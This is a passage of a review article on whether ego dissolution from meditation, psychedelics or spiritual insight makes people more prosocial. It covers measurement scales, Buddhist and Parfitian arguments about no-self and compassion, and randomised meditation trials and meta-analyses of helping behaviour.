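# Ego Dissolution and Prosocial Behaviour: Evidence from Meditation, Psychedelics and Spiritual Teachers, and Its Bearing on AI

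## What ego dissolution, awakening and prosocial behaviour mean and how they are measured

Ego dissolution is a temporary loss of the sense of being a self separate from the world. People report it most often after taking a classic psychedelic, a drug such as psilocybin, LSD or DMT that acts mainly on the brain's serotonin 2A receptors. Some long-term meditators report something similar. Several Buddhist and Hindu schools teach that the ordinary sense of a separate self is an illusion, and many contemplative teachers add that people who see through it become kinder. Some psychedelic researchers hold a similar view, and some writers on artificial intelligence have extended it to machines, arguing that a sufficiently wise AI would also be good. All these views depend on the empirical question of whether people treat others better once they lose the sense of a separate self.

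The word "selfless" makes the link between ego dissolution and prosocial behaviour look more obvious than it is, because it can describe either a person who has no sense of self or a person who puts others first. In *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018) warned against confusing the two. They thought that episodes of self-loss might be associated with lasting changes in prosocial behaviour, but they called the evidence preliminary. Prosocial behaviour means action that benefits others, such as giving, helping or sharing. Feeling compassion, or telling a researcher that one feels it, is not in itself prosocial behaviour.

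### Four meanings of "selfless"

The most ordinary meaning of ego dissolution is reduced self-focus. Self-focus is the share of a person's attention and concern that goes to themselves. It is high during a toothache and low in the middle of a good film. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch called the drop "unselfing". Kähönen (2023), in *Psychedelic unselfing*, uses her word for experiences in which the self becomes less prominent and people attend more to the world and to others. He distinguishes egocentric attention from egoism, by which he means moral failings such as narcissism or an inability to care for others. Most everyday experience centres on the self to a harmless degree, as when a student worries about an exam. People can also act selfishly while hardly thinking of themselves, as a con man may when he studies his victim.

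In *Self-centeredness and selflessness*, Dambrun (2017) found in two questionnaire studies that the two traits were separate dimensions. They shared about 6% of their variance in one study and were statistically unrelated in the other. A researcher who knows that someone has become less self-centred therefore knows little about whether they have become more selfless.

Ego dissolution is a temporary experience that can be blissful or terrifying. *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects* (Swanson, 2018) reports that psychedelics' effects on the sense of self range from a slight softening to complete dissolution, which is more likely at higher doses. Among meditators, the stronger forms occur mostly in people with a lot of practice.

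No-self (*anattā* in Pali) is the Buddhist doctrine that no lasting self exists. Someone can accept it from a book without ever having had an unusual experience, and a person who loses all sense of self for ten minutes can still believe in selves afterwards. *Psychedelic ego-dissolution* (Day and Zahavi, 2026) therefore separates the question of whether an experience has an owner from the question of whether the owner appears in the experience. A report of a drug trip could help to settle only the second question.

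Awakening is a lasting change in the sense of self that a tradition or a practitioner regards as spiritual attainment. It is the hardest of the four to measure without assuming the conclusion. Van Lente and Hogan (2026), in *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Oneness Experience Scale*, reviewed the existing questionnaires on oneness and enlightenment and found that some measure beliefs instead of experiences. Others, including the Enlightenment Scale, measure effects such as lasting improvements in attitude and behaviour. A scale that counts better behaviour as part of awakening cannot show that awakened people behave better.

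Evidence about one of the four does not necessarily apply to the others. In 2018, Millière and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that ego dissolution under a drug leads to any long-term reduction in thoughts about oneself. Many accounts of how a psychedelic might improve character depend on the episode causing such a lasting change.

### The narrative self and the bodily self

The meaning of "loss of self" also depends on which sense of self is lost. Philosophers commonly distinguish the narrative self, which is a person's life story made of memories, plans and beliefs about what kind of person they are, from a more basic sense of self that the philosopher Shaun Gallagher calls the minimal self. This is a person's awareness of being the one who is having this experience now, with no past or future attached. Many writers link it to the body.

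Millière and colleagues describe two ways the narrative self can fail. Thoughts about oneself may stop for a while, which both meditation and drugs seem able to cause. More drastically, a person may temporarily forget the facts of their own life, which seems more specific to drugs. One psychedelic user recalled forgetting that he was male, a human or a being on Earth.

The bodily sense of self also has parts, including the feeling that this body is mine, awareness of sensations in it, and the sense of being located somewhere. A person can lose some of these and keep others. In one case study, a meditator with about 20,000 hours of practice could enter a state in which he did not know where he was or which hand was his right, though a faint sense of having a body remained. *Body image phenomenology in reports of psychedelic and meditative experiences* (2026), which compared 90 psychedelic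 and 48 meditation narratives, also suggests that these parts are separable. The psychedelic reports more often described losing the body altogether, and the meditation reports more often described boundaries dissolving while the body remained present.

It is disputed whether anyone ever loses every form of self-awareness. The philosophers Chris Letheby and Raphaël Millière have argued that some people do, especially on 5-MeO-DMT, a short-acting and very intense psychedelic. Day and Zahavi object that Letheby drew on extracts from four trip reports and Millière on 23. They read 411 reports of 5-MeO-DMT experiences, of which just over half (223) described some form of ego dissolution and 53 described a heightened or expanded sense of self. They concluded that the reports do not establish that anyone lost all self-awareness, because the writers use words like "ego" loosely, often admit that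 they cannot describe or remember what happened, and frequently describe intense terror or bliss. Day and Zahavi acknowledge that the dispute is partly about how minimal something can be and still be called a "self". Either way, two people who both say that their self disappeared may have lost quite different things, and there is no reason to expect losing track of one's left hand to affect generosity in the same way as ceasing to brood about one's career.

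### The Ego-Dissolution Inventory

Researchers often measured ego dissolution with a single question before *Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics* (Nour, Evans and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Ego-Dissolution Inventory. People rate eight statements from 0 ("No, not more than usually") to 100 ("Yes, entirely or completely"), and their score is the average. Four of the statements are about losing the self, for example "I lost all sense of ego" and "All notion of self and identity dissolved away". Two are about unity ("I felt at one with the universe" and "I felt a sense of union with others"). The other two are about feeling less self-important and being "far less absorbed by my own issues and concerns".

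Nour and colleagues mixed these with eight contrasting statements about what they called ego inflation, such as "I felt especially assertive" and "I felt more important or special than others". They recruited 691 people online, partly through groups interested in psychedelics and partly through general sites such as Reddit and Mumsnet. Participants rated 1,828 past experiences with psychedelics, cocaine and alcohol, many of them years old. The ratings fell into two clusters that matched the two sets of statements. Ego dissolution was associated with psychedelics, and ego inflation mainly with cocaine. The clusters were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.11, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect opposition), so a high score for dissolution does not rule out inflation in the same experience.

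The inventory counts more than loss of self, which complicates its use in studying kindness. If someone gives 100 to the two statements about unity and the two about self-importance and personal concerns, and 0 to the four about losing the self, they score 50 for ego dissolution without reporting any loss of self. Such a pattern must be rare, because answers to the eight statements tend to rise and fall together. Still, when a study finds that people with high scores also feel more connected to others, the link is partly built in, because the score already counts feelings of unity.

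Day and Zahavi criticise the inventory's wording because no statement tells respondents what "self" or "ego" means. Millière and colleagues, who include Robin Carhart-Harris, a co-author of the inventory, note that it does not separate loss of the life story from loss of the bodily self. The single cluster may not be stable either. *Adaptation and latent structure of the Brazilian version of the Ego Dissolution Inventory* (2024) reports that, among 528 respondents, the same eight statements split into two or three clusters, depending on the statistical criterion.

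Other questionnaires deliberately divide the experience into parts. In *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale*, Lynn, McDonald and colleagues (2023) gave 527 American undergraduates ten statements about ego dissolution in everyday life. The answers fell into two groups, Ego-Loss and Unity, as they had in the group's earlier study. There, Ego-Loss was associated with negative mood and with depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself that can be a psychiatric symptom, while Unity was associated with positive experiences of oneness. Van Lente and Hogan analysed 762 people's responses to 84 statements and found that ego dissolution, connection with everything and compassion formed separate clusters. On a scale from 1 to 5, compassion averaged 4.39 and ego dissolution 2.56, so many people report a good deal of compassion with little ego dissolution.

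Psychedelic studies also use mystical-experience questionnaires, which measure more than ego dissolution. In the 30-item Mystical Experience Questionnaire, 75 of the 150 points are for unity and insight, 30 for joy and other positive moods, 30 for losing the usual sense of time and space, and 15 for finding the experience impossible to describe (*Enhanced meaning in life following psychedelic use*, 2025). A frightening disintegration of the self could therefore score high on the Ego-Dissolution Inventory but only moderately on this questionnaire. The two still overlap heavily. Nour and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between their inventory and seven unity questions from the mystical questionnaire. Both record what people remember and how they choose to describe it.

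### A ladder from feeling to conduct

Prosocial outcomes vary as much as the experiences do, and they can be roughly ranked by how much they require of a person.

Felt connection is the weakest measure of prosocial behaviour, because people can say they feel connected without giving anything up or committing to anything. The 2026 study *Using chills-inducing music to augment self-transcendence, emotional breakthrough, and psychological insight*, for instance, measured it after meditation with the Watts Connectedness Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I felt that everything is interconnected".

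The next measure is self-reported compassion, where people say how much warmth they feel towards others or how often they help. Their answers are informative, but people like to think well of themselves, and someone who has just spent eight weeks on a kindness course has a reason to report becoming kinder.

At the third level of measurement, researchers observe what people do. They may test whether participants give up a chair for a stranger on crutches, or they may use an economic game. In the simplest of these, the dictator game, a participant receives $10, may give any part of it to a stranger and keeps the rest. The stranger has no say and gives nothing back, so a purely self-interested participant would give nothing. The amount given therefore shows how much money the participant gave up to benefit someone else.

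Even then, the motive can be unclear. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* (2015) defines altruism as a motivation to benefit others even if one ends up worse off, and notes that fear of punishment can produce the same behaviour. So can concern for reputation. The review *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (2015) reports that people are much less willing to share when nobody can find out who gave what. Generosity in an anonymous game is therefore stronger evidence of altruism than generosity in a public one. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) measured these three kinds of behaviour over nine months of training. It found that they were distinct components, and that training in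 attention, in compassion and related feelings, or in understanding other minds affected them differently. A study that measures only one component can therefore easily mislead readers about the others.

The most demanding test of prosocial behaviour is how someone treats a spouse, an employee or a dependent student over years, including when kindness requires sacrifice and no researcher is present. This conduct is also closest to what the contemplative traditions promise. No questionnaire or game measures it well, and giving away 3 dollars of an experimenter's money is weak evidence of it. The better evidence comes from people who lived or worked with the person, and sometimes from courts and formal investigations, but it is patchy.

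### Reading the numbers

An effect size expresses a result on a standard scale, so readers can compare studies that used different measures. For a difference between two groups, researchers divide the gap between the averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If meditators give $3.00 on average, a comparison group gives $2.50, and the standard deviation is $2, the effect size is 0.25. Researchers write it as *d*, *g* or SMD, which are calculated slightly differently. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For an association between two measures, researchers use the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1.

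An active control is a comparison group that spends the same number of hours on another credible activity, such as a relaxation class with an equally friendly teacher. People on a waiting list get none of the attention, company or hope that comes with a course, so those factors, rather than meditation, may explain a difference between them and meditators.

Expectation effects are changes caused by what participants believe will happen to them. They are a particular problem in this field because volunteers for meditation and psychedelic studies have often heard beforehand that the experience makes people more loving. A placebo seldom solves the problem in psychedelic studies, since most people can tell within an hour or two whether they have taken a strong dose. Swanson also lists expectations among the factors that shape the drug experience itself.

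Publication bias arises when researchers and journals publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. If ten small trials test whether meditation increases giving and only the four with encouraging results are published, a reader who averages those four will overestimate the effect, even if each was carefully run.

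## Why losing the sense of self might, or might not, lead to compassion

Much of the philosophical debate about no-self and compassion concerns a few verses by Śāntideva, an Indian Buddhist monk who lived between the late 7th and the mid-8th century (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Śāntideva*). His poem the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* is a guide for bodhisattvas, people who set out to become Buddhas so that they can free all beings from suffering. In its eighth chapter he seems to argue that anyone who understands that there is no lasting self should care about everyone's suffering equally. His argument is about what people have reason to do, so even if it failed, ego dissolution could still cause people to be kinder.

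### Śāntideva's argument

The core of the argument is in verses 101 to 103, and runs roughly as follows:

1. There is no lasting self. A person is a series of mental and physical events that people group under one name, much as they call a large number of soldiers an army.
2. So no suffering ultimately has an owner, and nothing marks my suffering as special.
3. People should prevent suffering. (Everyone agrees on this, Śāntideva adds.)
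4. If suffering is worth preventing simply because it is suffering, the same goes for all of it.
5. Therefore people should prevent all suffering equally, whoever it seems to belong to.

An egoist will reply that his own toothache hurts him and a stranger's does not. Śāntideva answers this a few verses earlier. Future pain does not hurt the egoist now either, yet he takes steps to avoid it. If the person who will feel that pain is not strictly the same person as the egoist today, the egoist is already protecting someone else. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, find this argument interesting but unconvincing, because people are causally connected to their future selves in a way they are not connected to strangers. For example, a man who drinks too much tonight will have the hangover himself.

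Priest and colleagues also report that a shorter, earlier version of the poem survives, and that the verses about ownerless suffering appear to be later additions. In the earlier version, the poet asks readers to identify with other people as parts of one world, and compares this to a hand protecting a foot because both belong to one body. The current passage therefore mixes two ideas, that the self is larger than people think and that there is no self. This distinction resembles the one between Unity and Ego-Loss in the questionnaire by Lynn and colleagues. The comparison with a body is weak, because hands and feet belong to a single working organism, whereas people have interests that often conflict.

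### Parfit's parallel case

The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar position without Buddhist premises in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He defended reductionism about persons, the view that a person's existence over time consists of facts about bodies, brains and connected experiences, with no further fact about who someone is.

He argued for this with an imaginary case in which surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up remember her life and share her character. They are two people, so they cannot both be Anna. Yet it would be strange for her to fear the operation as she fears death, since everything she values about surviving is present in both of them. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connections, such as memory, intention and character, rather than identity itself. These connections come in degrees,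 and Anna has far more of them with herself tomorrow than with herself in forty years.

Parfit thought this weakened the case for special concern about one's own distant future. He also thought it made the boundaries between lives less morally important, so it became more plausible to focus on how much suffering there is than on who has it. He was less certain than Śāntideva. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, notes that Parfit considered whether reductionism leaves people with no reason to care about their own futures or whether psychological connections still justify special concern. Parfit thought both views were defensible and did not choose between them.

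Derek Parfit wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his mind about personal identity. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people's. This is one man's account of his feelings, and he had been thinking hard about ethics for years before he wrote it. Someone who had never cared much about others might have noticed only that they were less concerned about their own life.

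The philosopher Susan Wolf replied that nothing about how to live follows from reductionism, since people can go on caring about persons whatever persons turn out to be made of. In *Altruism in the Charnel Ground*, Harris thinks her reply probably works against Parfit, but that Śāntideva can answer it, though only with the help of other Buddhist claims about impermanence and how unsatisfying ordinary life is.

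### Equal care and equal indifference

Steps 1, 2 and 4 of Śāntideva's argument require only that people treat all suffering alike. Suppose Anna's concern for her own pain is 10 on some scale, and her concern for a stranger's is 2. If nothing makes her pain special, the two numbers should be the same. She could raise the 2 to 10, but she would be just as impartial if she lowered the 10 to 2, or if she set both to zero and prevented nobody's suffering, including her own.

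Śāntideva acknowledges this choice in verse 103, where he writes that if suffering is not worth preventing, neither is one's own. Only step 3 rules out indifference, so the argument's reason to care comes from that step, which is not about the self.

Śāntideva defends step 3 by saying that nobody disputes it. Harris objects that the people who accept it also believe in lasting persons, and might stop accepting it if they gave up that belief. Most of them also think it acceptable to put themselves somewhat ahead of others. Śāntideva uses no-self to reject that opinion while keeping step 3, and Harris sees no reason why no-self should undermine only one of them. Harris imagines a world in which suffering occurs in flashes unconnected to any other mental event, and has no intuition about whether anyone ought to prevent it.

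Śāntideva's dilemma, as Harris calls it, is that if everyday persons are real enough for their suffering to matter, they are also real enough to justify selfishness, but if they are not, apathy is as reasonable as altruism. Śāntideva could answer that suffering matters because it occurs within a connected stream of experience, but each person would then have a reason to look after their own stream first.

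The 15th-century Tibetan commentator rGyal tshab does not rely on the unreality of persons. As Priest and colleagues reconstruct his reading, the argument starts from the premise that suffering is bad in itself and adds that all beings alike want to avoid it, so nobody can claim special treatment. Priest and colleagues point out that this begs the question, because anyone who grants that suffering is bad no matter whose it is has already accepted that all of it should be eliminated, which makes the rest of the argument unnecessary.

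That criticism is a little too strong. Many people think all suffering is bad but still give their own far more weight, and an argument against the extra weight could persuade some of them. The argument would work by redirecting their existing concern, so it could not create concern in someone who had none.

Not all philosophers who rejected the ordinary self drew Śāntideva's conclusion. The Hindu philosopher Śaṅkara and the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa both rejected the individual self. But according to *Two concepts of altruism*, a 2010 essay, neither treated this as a justification for altruism, because both saw one's own liberation from suffering as the primary goal.

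### Williams's objection and the replies

Buddhist philosophers distinguish ultimate truth, which concerns what still exists after careful analysis, from conventional truth, which covers everyday talk of things like people. In *Altruism and Reality* (1998), the scholar of Buddhism Paul Williams used this distinction against Śāntideva. He argued that if only ultimate selves are unreal, everyday people still exist, and an egoist can still tell himself apart from his neighbour and put himself first. If everyday people are unreal too, there is nobody to help and nobody to do the helping. Helping requires telling people apart, as a lifeguard must to know which swimmer is drowning. Williams therefore subtitled his chapter "How Śāntideva Destroyed the Bodhisattva Path". He also thought it incoherent to speak of a pain that nobody has.

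Most of the replies accept that people exist in the everyday sense. Harris borrows from the scholar Barbra Clayton a comparison with arguments against discrimination. An employer who treats two applicants differently must point to a relevant difference between them, and being able to tell them apart is not enough. Similarly, the egoist's ability to distinguish himself from Archibald gives him no reason to favour himself. This seems a good answer to the first half of Williams's objection, but it does not rule out indifference to everyone, since an employer who rejects every applicant does not discriminate either.

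In *The Reality of Altruism*, Siderits (2000) offers a more ambitious defence. He argues that the idea of a lasting person is a useful convention that children have to learn. A small child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" does not care. Adults teach children to identify with their future selves because this prevents suffering, for example by making them less likely to choose a small pleasure now that leads to greater pain later. If the convention exists to prevent suffering, people can improve on it by learning to identify with strangers too, whenever they can help them.

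Siderits (2000), in *Reply to Paul Williams*, concedes that this defence fails if pains must ultimately have subjects. His account of how the convention arose raises a further difficulty. He suggests that early human groups that taught their young to plan for the long term survived to become our ancestors. If so, the convention may have spread because it kept people alive, and may never have been aimed at reducing everybody's suffering. The defence would then depend on the separate moral premise that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, which is step 3 again.

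The defence is even harder to make within Śāntideva's own school, Madhyamaka, whose members held that nothing ultimately exists, including pain. As Priest and colleagues observe, if people could disregard whatever exists only conventionally, they could disregard suffering too. Siderits suggests that Śāntideva was teaching in stages, provisionally treating pains as real in the eighth chapter and correcting this in the ninth.

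Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, questions Williams's assumption that the everyday person must be a separate individual. Harris understands Wetlesen to mean that a person can regard other people's selves as part of their own, and doubts that this fits verses about suffering with no owner. This view would also change the explanation of kindness, because someone who counted the whole world as herself could help everyone out of self-interest.

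Harris discusses another reply, John Pettit's claim that selfishness comes from an instinctive clinging to the self and disappears when the clinging does. Harris answers that losing this clinging makes equal concern possible but doesn't give anyone a motive for it. If the mind is compassionate by nature, as some Buddhist schools hold, losing the clinging would be enough to produce compassion. That view is largely a claim about human psychology, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

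### Accepting the argument and acting on it

Even a flawless argument might not change anyone's behaviour. Anna could accept that a stranger's suffering matters as much as her own and the next day, late for lunch, walk past a man who has collapsed in the street. Many people who have never doubted that they have a self would stop to help him. Closing the logical gap between Śāntideva's premises and his conclusion would therefore not close the motivational gap between Anna's opinion and her conduct, or vice versa.

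Buddhist teachers knew about the second gap. Priest and colleagues describe the standard sequence of training as study, then analysis, then meditation, which turns a conclusion into a habitual way of responding. They also describe a reading in which the verses are a meditation exercise and contain no argument. The verses appear in the poem's chapter on meditation, but the Indian commentator Prajñākaramati analysed them as formal reasoning. They can be both, because some Buddhist meditation consists of working through arguments.

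Harris leans towards reading the no-self teaching as an exercise. Practitioners think about the unreality of the self when they notice themselves becoming attached to their own interests, and about the suffering of real, everyday people when they become apathetic. The exercise works only for someone who has already decided to help others. On this reading, apathy is a foreseeable side effect of dwelling on no-self, and the exercise includes a remedy for it.

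People who succeed in losing their sense of self might notice their sacrifices less. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Buddhist Ethics and the Bodhisattva Path*, a review of a later book by Harris, endorses his view that the altruism Śāntideva recommends is not self-sacrifice. Someone who has trained for years may give money away gladly, but an observer can still measure how much they gave.

### How a weaker sense of self could affect behaviour

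Buddhist psychology also contains a causal theory of selfishness. In *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues (2015) explain that, according to Śāntideva's Mahāyāna tradition, people first mistake themselves for real, separate selves and then treat themselves and what belongs to them as especially important, which leads to self-centred craving and hostility. One scripture that Śāntideva quotes compares the false view of self to the root of a tree, whose branches, leaves and flowers dry up when the root is cut.

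The psychologist Michaël Dambrun and the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard proposed a modern version in 2011. They contrasted self-centred functioning, in which people chase pleasure and avoid discomfort for themselves, with selfless functioning, in which people give the self less importance and distinguish less sharply between themselves and others. They mainly wanted to explain lasting happiness, but they also associated selfless functioning with kindness, empathy and compassion. That association needs testing, since Dambrun later found, using questionnaires, that low self-centredness and selflessness were largely separate.

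Losing the sense of self could plausibly lead to compassion by freeing attention for other people. A man at a party who is wondering whether he looks foolish may not see that the woman beside him is close to tears. If he stops worrying about himself, he can notice her, feel concern and offer to take her home. But each of these steps can fail. He may notice the music instead. He may notice her distress but find it so unpleasant that he leaves the room. Or he may feel great tenderness towards her but do nothing to help.

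Other parts of moral life seem to need a fairly strong sense of self. A person can feel guilty about an insult only if he thinks of himself as the one who delivered it, and he can keep a promise he made months ago only if he treats it as his own. Siderits, who defends the doctrine of no-self, says children must learn to see past deeds as theirs before they can feel regret, and that the concept of a person makes self-scrutiny and self-control possible. If ego dissolution weakened these habits, it could make people more relaxed but also less reliable.

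Repetti (2012) gives the extreme form of the worry in the subtitle of *Buddhist Hard Determinism*, "No Self, No Free Will, No Responsibility". Buddhist philosophers have long answered that the everyday person is enough for responsibility. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nāgasena tells the king that an adult is conventionally the same person as the infant he once was, and appeals to the practice of punishing criminals to show why this matters. This answer defends the doctrine of no-self, but someone who comes out of an overwhelming experience feeling that nothing was ever really "me" may not distinguish the everyday person from a self as carefully as Nāgasena did.

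Garfield and colleagues describe another Buddhist response, widening responsibility until it covers everyone. Agency and blame then matter less than how an action affects the suffering of all beings. They add that compensating a neighbour for a wrecked garden does not undo the damage. But a person who feels equally responsible for everybody may feel no special duty to that neighbour, even though most people would think he has such a duty.

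The two accounts are compatible, because the same change in the sense of self could make someone more generous to strangers but slower to apologise to his wife.

### Why Buddhist traditions train ethics separately

Buddhist traditions commonly divide the path into three trainings. Ethics covers speech, action and livelihood; concentration covers effort, mindfulness and meditation; and insight covers correct views and intentions, including the understanding of no-self. Garfield and colleagues think it is too narrow to call only the first ethical, because in the Buddhist view even a mistaken belief about the self is a moral matter. But monks who practise concentration must still follow separate rules against lying and stealing.

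Śāntideva's scheme separates the skills further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva (fl. 8th c.)* lists giving, good conduct, patient endurance, heroic strength, meditation and metaphysical insight. Śāntideva presents the commitment to help all beings in the third chapter of his poem, long before the verses on ownerless suffering. Buddhaghosa arranged his manual, the *Path of Purification*, in a similar way. The part on concentration covers how to extend loving-kindness to all beings, and the part on insight covers no-self.

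If insight into no-self reliably produced good conduct, this separate instruction would be hard to explain. It suggests that generations of teachers did not trust insight alone to produce good conduct, though insight may still contribute, since the traditions hold that the trainings support one another. A modern participant who takes psilocybin once, or follows a mindfulness course with no ethical teaching, receives only part of what Śāntideva prescribed. If the experience left the participant no kinder, a Buddhist could reasonably reply that nobody had tested the whole path.

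### What each theory predicts

If kindness is natural and self-concern blocks it, as Pettit's reply requires, then anything that reliably reduces self-concern should increase helping. Mindfulness meditation and psychedelics should both do this without any instruction in kindness, and the participants whose self-concern falls the most should help the most.

Harris's account implies that the results will depend on what people already value and what else they are learning. If so, compassion meditation should increase prosocial behaviour more than mindfulness meditation that reduces self-focus by the same amount, and a psychedelic should affect a committed charity worker differently from someone who admires ruthlessness. If people become kind because of the larger self described in the poem's earlier version, unity scores should predict helping better than ego-loss scores.

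Equal indifference is harder to detect, because it can look like generosity. In a dictator game, a participant who has stopped caring about money may hand over all $10. A better test would make people work for the money, for instance by squeezing a handgrip, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. Someone who had come to care equally would squeeze harder for the stranger than before, while someone who had become equally indifferent would stop making much effort for either. Parfit's argument also implies that people who no longer believe in a lasting self should give less priority to their own distant future. Garfield and colleagues examined related predictions among Tibetan Buddhists and called the results curious.

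If morality depends on a sense of self, losing that sense should weaken particular kinds of moral behaviour. People might donate as much to charity as before but do less to compensate someone they had harmed, a possibility that researchers have tested with meditation. They might also break more promises. An experiment that measured only gifts to strangers would miss both effects.

If the main obstacle to compassionate behaviour is motivational, people will agree more strongly after losing the sense of self that everyone's suffering matters equally, but they will behave as they did before. To test this, a study has to record both opinions and conduct. Studies of psychedelics also have to measure conduct after the drug has worn off, because people who cannot distinguish themselves from their surroundings are unable to help anyone.

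## Randomised trials of meditation and helping

People who sign up for a meditation course may already be kinder than average, so comparing meditators with everyone else cannot show what meditation does. In a randomised trial, researchers recruit people who are willing to take the course and randomly choose who gets it. If the groups later behave differently, the most likely causes are the course and the attention and expectations that came with it. Researchers have run several dozen such trials that measured prosocial behaviour, most of them small.

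### Giving up a chair

In 2013 the psychologist Paul Condon and his colleagues published an experiment with volunteers from the Boston area who had little or no experience of meditation. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to an eight-week course in mindfulness meditation, an eight-week course in compassion meditation, or a waiting list. A Tibetan Buddhist lama taught both courses for two hours a week, and participants practised at home with 20-minute recordings. Only the compassion course included discussion of other people's suffering.

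After the eight weeks, participants came to the laboratory for what they thought were tests of cognitive ability. The real test took place in the waiting area, where actors sat in two of the three chairs and the participant took the third. A minute later another actor arrived on crutches, wincing and wearing a walking boot. She looked at her phone, sighed and leaned against the wall. The seated actors ignored her, which usually makes bystanders less likely to help. The researchers counted participants as having helped only if they offered her the chair within two minutes. None of the actors knew who had taken a course.

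Ten of the 20 meditators (50%) gave up their chair, compared with 3 of the 19 people on the waiting list (16%), so the meditators were about three times as likely to help. *Model Behavior*, an account from the Mind & Life Institute, which funded the study, says five times, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of helping were 10 to 10 among meditators and 3 to 16 on the waiting list, a ratio of 5.3.

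The result depends on very few people. If two of the ten helpers had stayed seated, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant by the usual standard, because chance alone would produce a gap that large more than 5% of the time. Also, 26 of the 67 people who enrolled dropped out before the training ended. If inconsiderate people were more likely to quit the weekly class than the waiting list, the gap could have appeared without anyone becoming kinder.

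The lama co-wrote the paper, and people on the waiting list had no teacher. Condon and his colleagues doubted that a caring teacher explained the result, because the mindfulness group helped about as often as the compassion group even though the lama had taught them nothing about compassion. But the groups were small (4 of 9 people helped in one and 6 of 11 in the other), so a large difference between the courses could easily have gone unnoticed.

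Condon and two colleagues later addressed some of these problems in *Mindfulness and Compassion* (2015), which repeated the test with an active control. The students learned either mindfulness or general cognitive skills from a smartphone app, so no charismatic teacher was present. Those who had learned mindfulness gave up their seats more often. They were no better at judging what other people felt, which suggests that a better understanding of others was not the reason they helped more.

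*Does Mindfulness Training without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* (Berry, Hoerr and colleagues, 2020) lists four experiments in which people trained in mindfulness took this test or a close variant. All four favoured meditation, with effect sizes from 0.27 to 1.16. The samples ranged from 26 to 75 people, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

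### Paying to help a stranger

Giving up a chair means standing for a couple of minutes. *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering* (Weng, Fox and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would help when it cost them money. For two weeks, participants listened to a 30-minute recording each day. One group practised compassion for a loved one, themselves, a stranger and a person they found difficult. The other group practised reappraisal, which means reinterpreting stressful events in their own lives to feel less upset. Reappraisal was a good active control because it is also a way of managing emotions.

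Participants then played an online game in which they watched a player with $10 give only $1 to another player who had nothing. Each participant had $5 and could spend any part of it to make the richer player hand over twice that amount. Spending $2, for example, would move $4 and leave the two players with $5 each. Participants took home whatever they did not spend.

The compassion group spent $1.14 on average and the reappraisal group spent $0.62, an effect size of 0.65. The compassion group also spent more than a separate sample of people who had received no training, which suggests that the difference did not arise only because reappraisal made people less generous by teaching them to soothe themselves.

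The payment is an imperfect measure of compassion because it takes money from the unfair player as well as giving it to the victim, so someone who felt nothing for the victim might have paid out of anger. Weng and colleagues had some evidence against this, since people in the untrained sample who described themselves as more concerned for others spent more (*r* = 0.43). Other weaknesses are harder to answer. Nobody measured generosity before the training, and the analysis excluded 15 of the 56 people who finished, for suspecting that the other players were not real, which left about 20 people in each group.

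Participants also looked at pictures of people suffering, such as a burn victim or a crying child, before and after the training. In the compassion group, those whose reported emotional arousal fell the most tended to spend the most. The reappraisal group showed no such pattern. Compassion training may work by making suffering less overwhelming, so that people act more readily on their concern for others, but a correlation among 20 people is weak evidence for this.

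### Combining the trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a weighted average. At least five meta-analyses cover meditation and prosocial outcomes, and all five found a positive average effect.

Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, searched for randomised trials with healthy adults. Luberto, Shinday and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation on Empathy*, accepted trials in any population. Berry and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of mindfulness, so they excluded compassion meditation, courses with ethical teaching and all questionnaire measures. *Others in Mind* (2023) combined trials of mindfulness programmes, with and without ethical content, that measured behaviour. Valor, Martínez-de-Ibarreta and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of loving-kindness meditation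 on prosocial behavior*, combined three of their own experiments on brief loving-kindness meditation with seven others.

| Meta-analysis | Studies included | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Kreplin and colleagues | 16 trials of various kinds of meditation | *r* = 0.26 |
| Luberto and colleagues | 26 trials, mostly of compassion meditation | SMD = 0.40 for self-reports, 0.45 for observed outcomes |
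| Berry and colleagues | 29 samples, mindfulness meditation only | *g* = 0.43 |
| *Others in Mind* | 24 studies of mindfulness programmes | *g* = 0.27 |
| Valor and colleagues | 10 experiments with active controls | *d* = 0.30 |

Kreplin and colleagues' average of 0.26 looks like the smallest in the table because it is a correlation, whereas the others are differences between groups. With groups of equal size, it corresponds to a *d* of about 0.54, which is the largest of the five averages, even though the article has "limited" in its title. The five averages are not independent, because some of the same trials appear in several of them.

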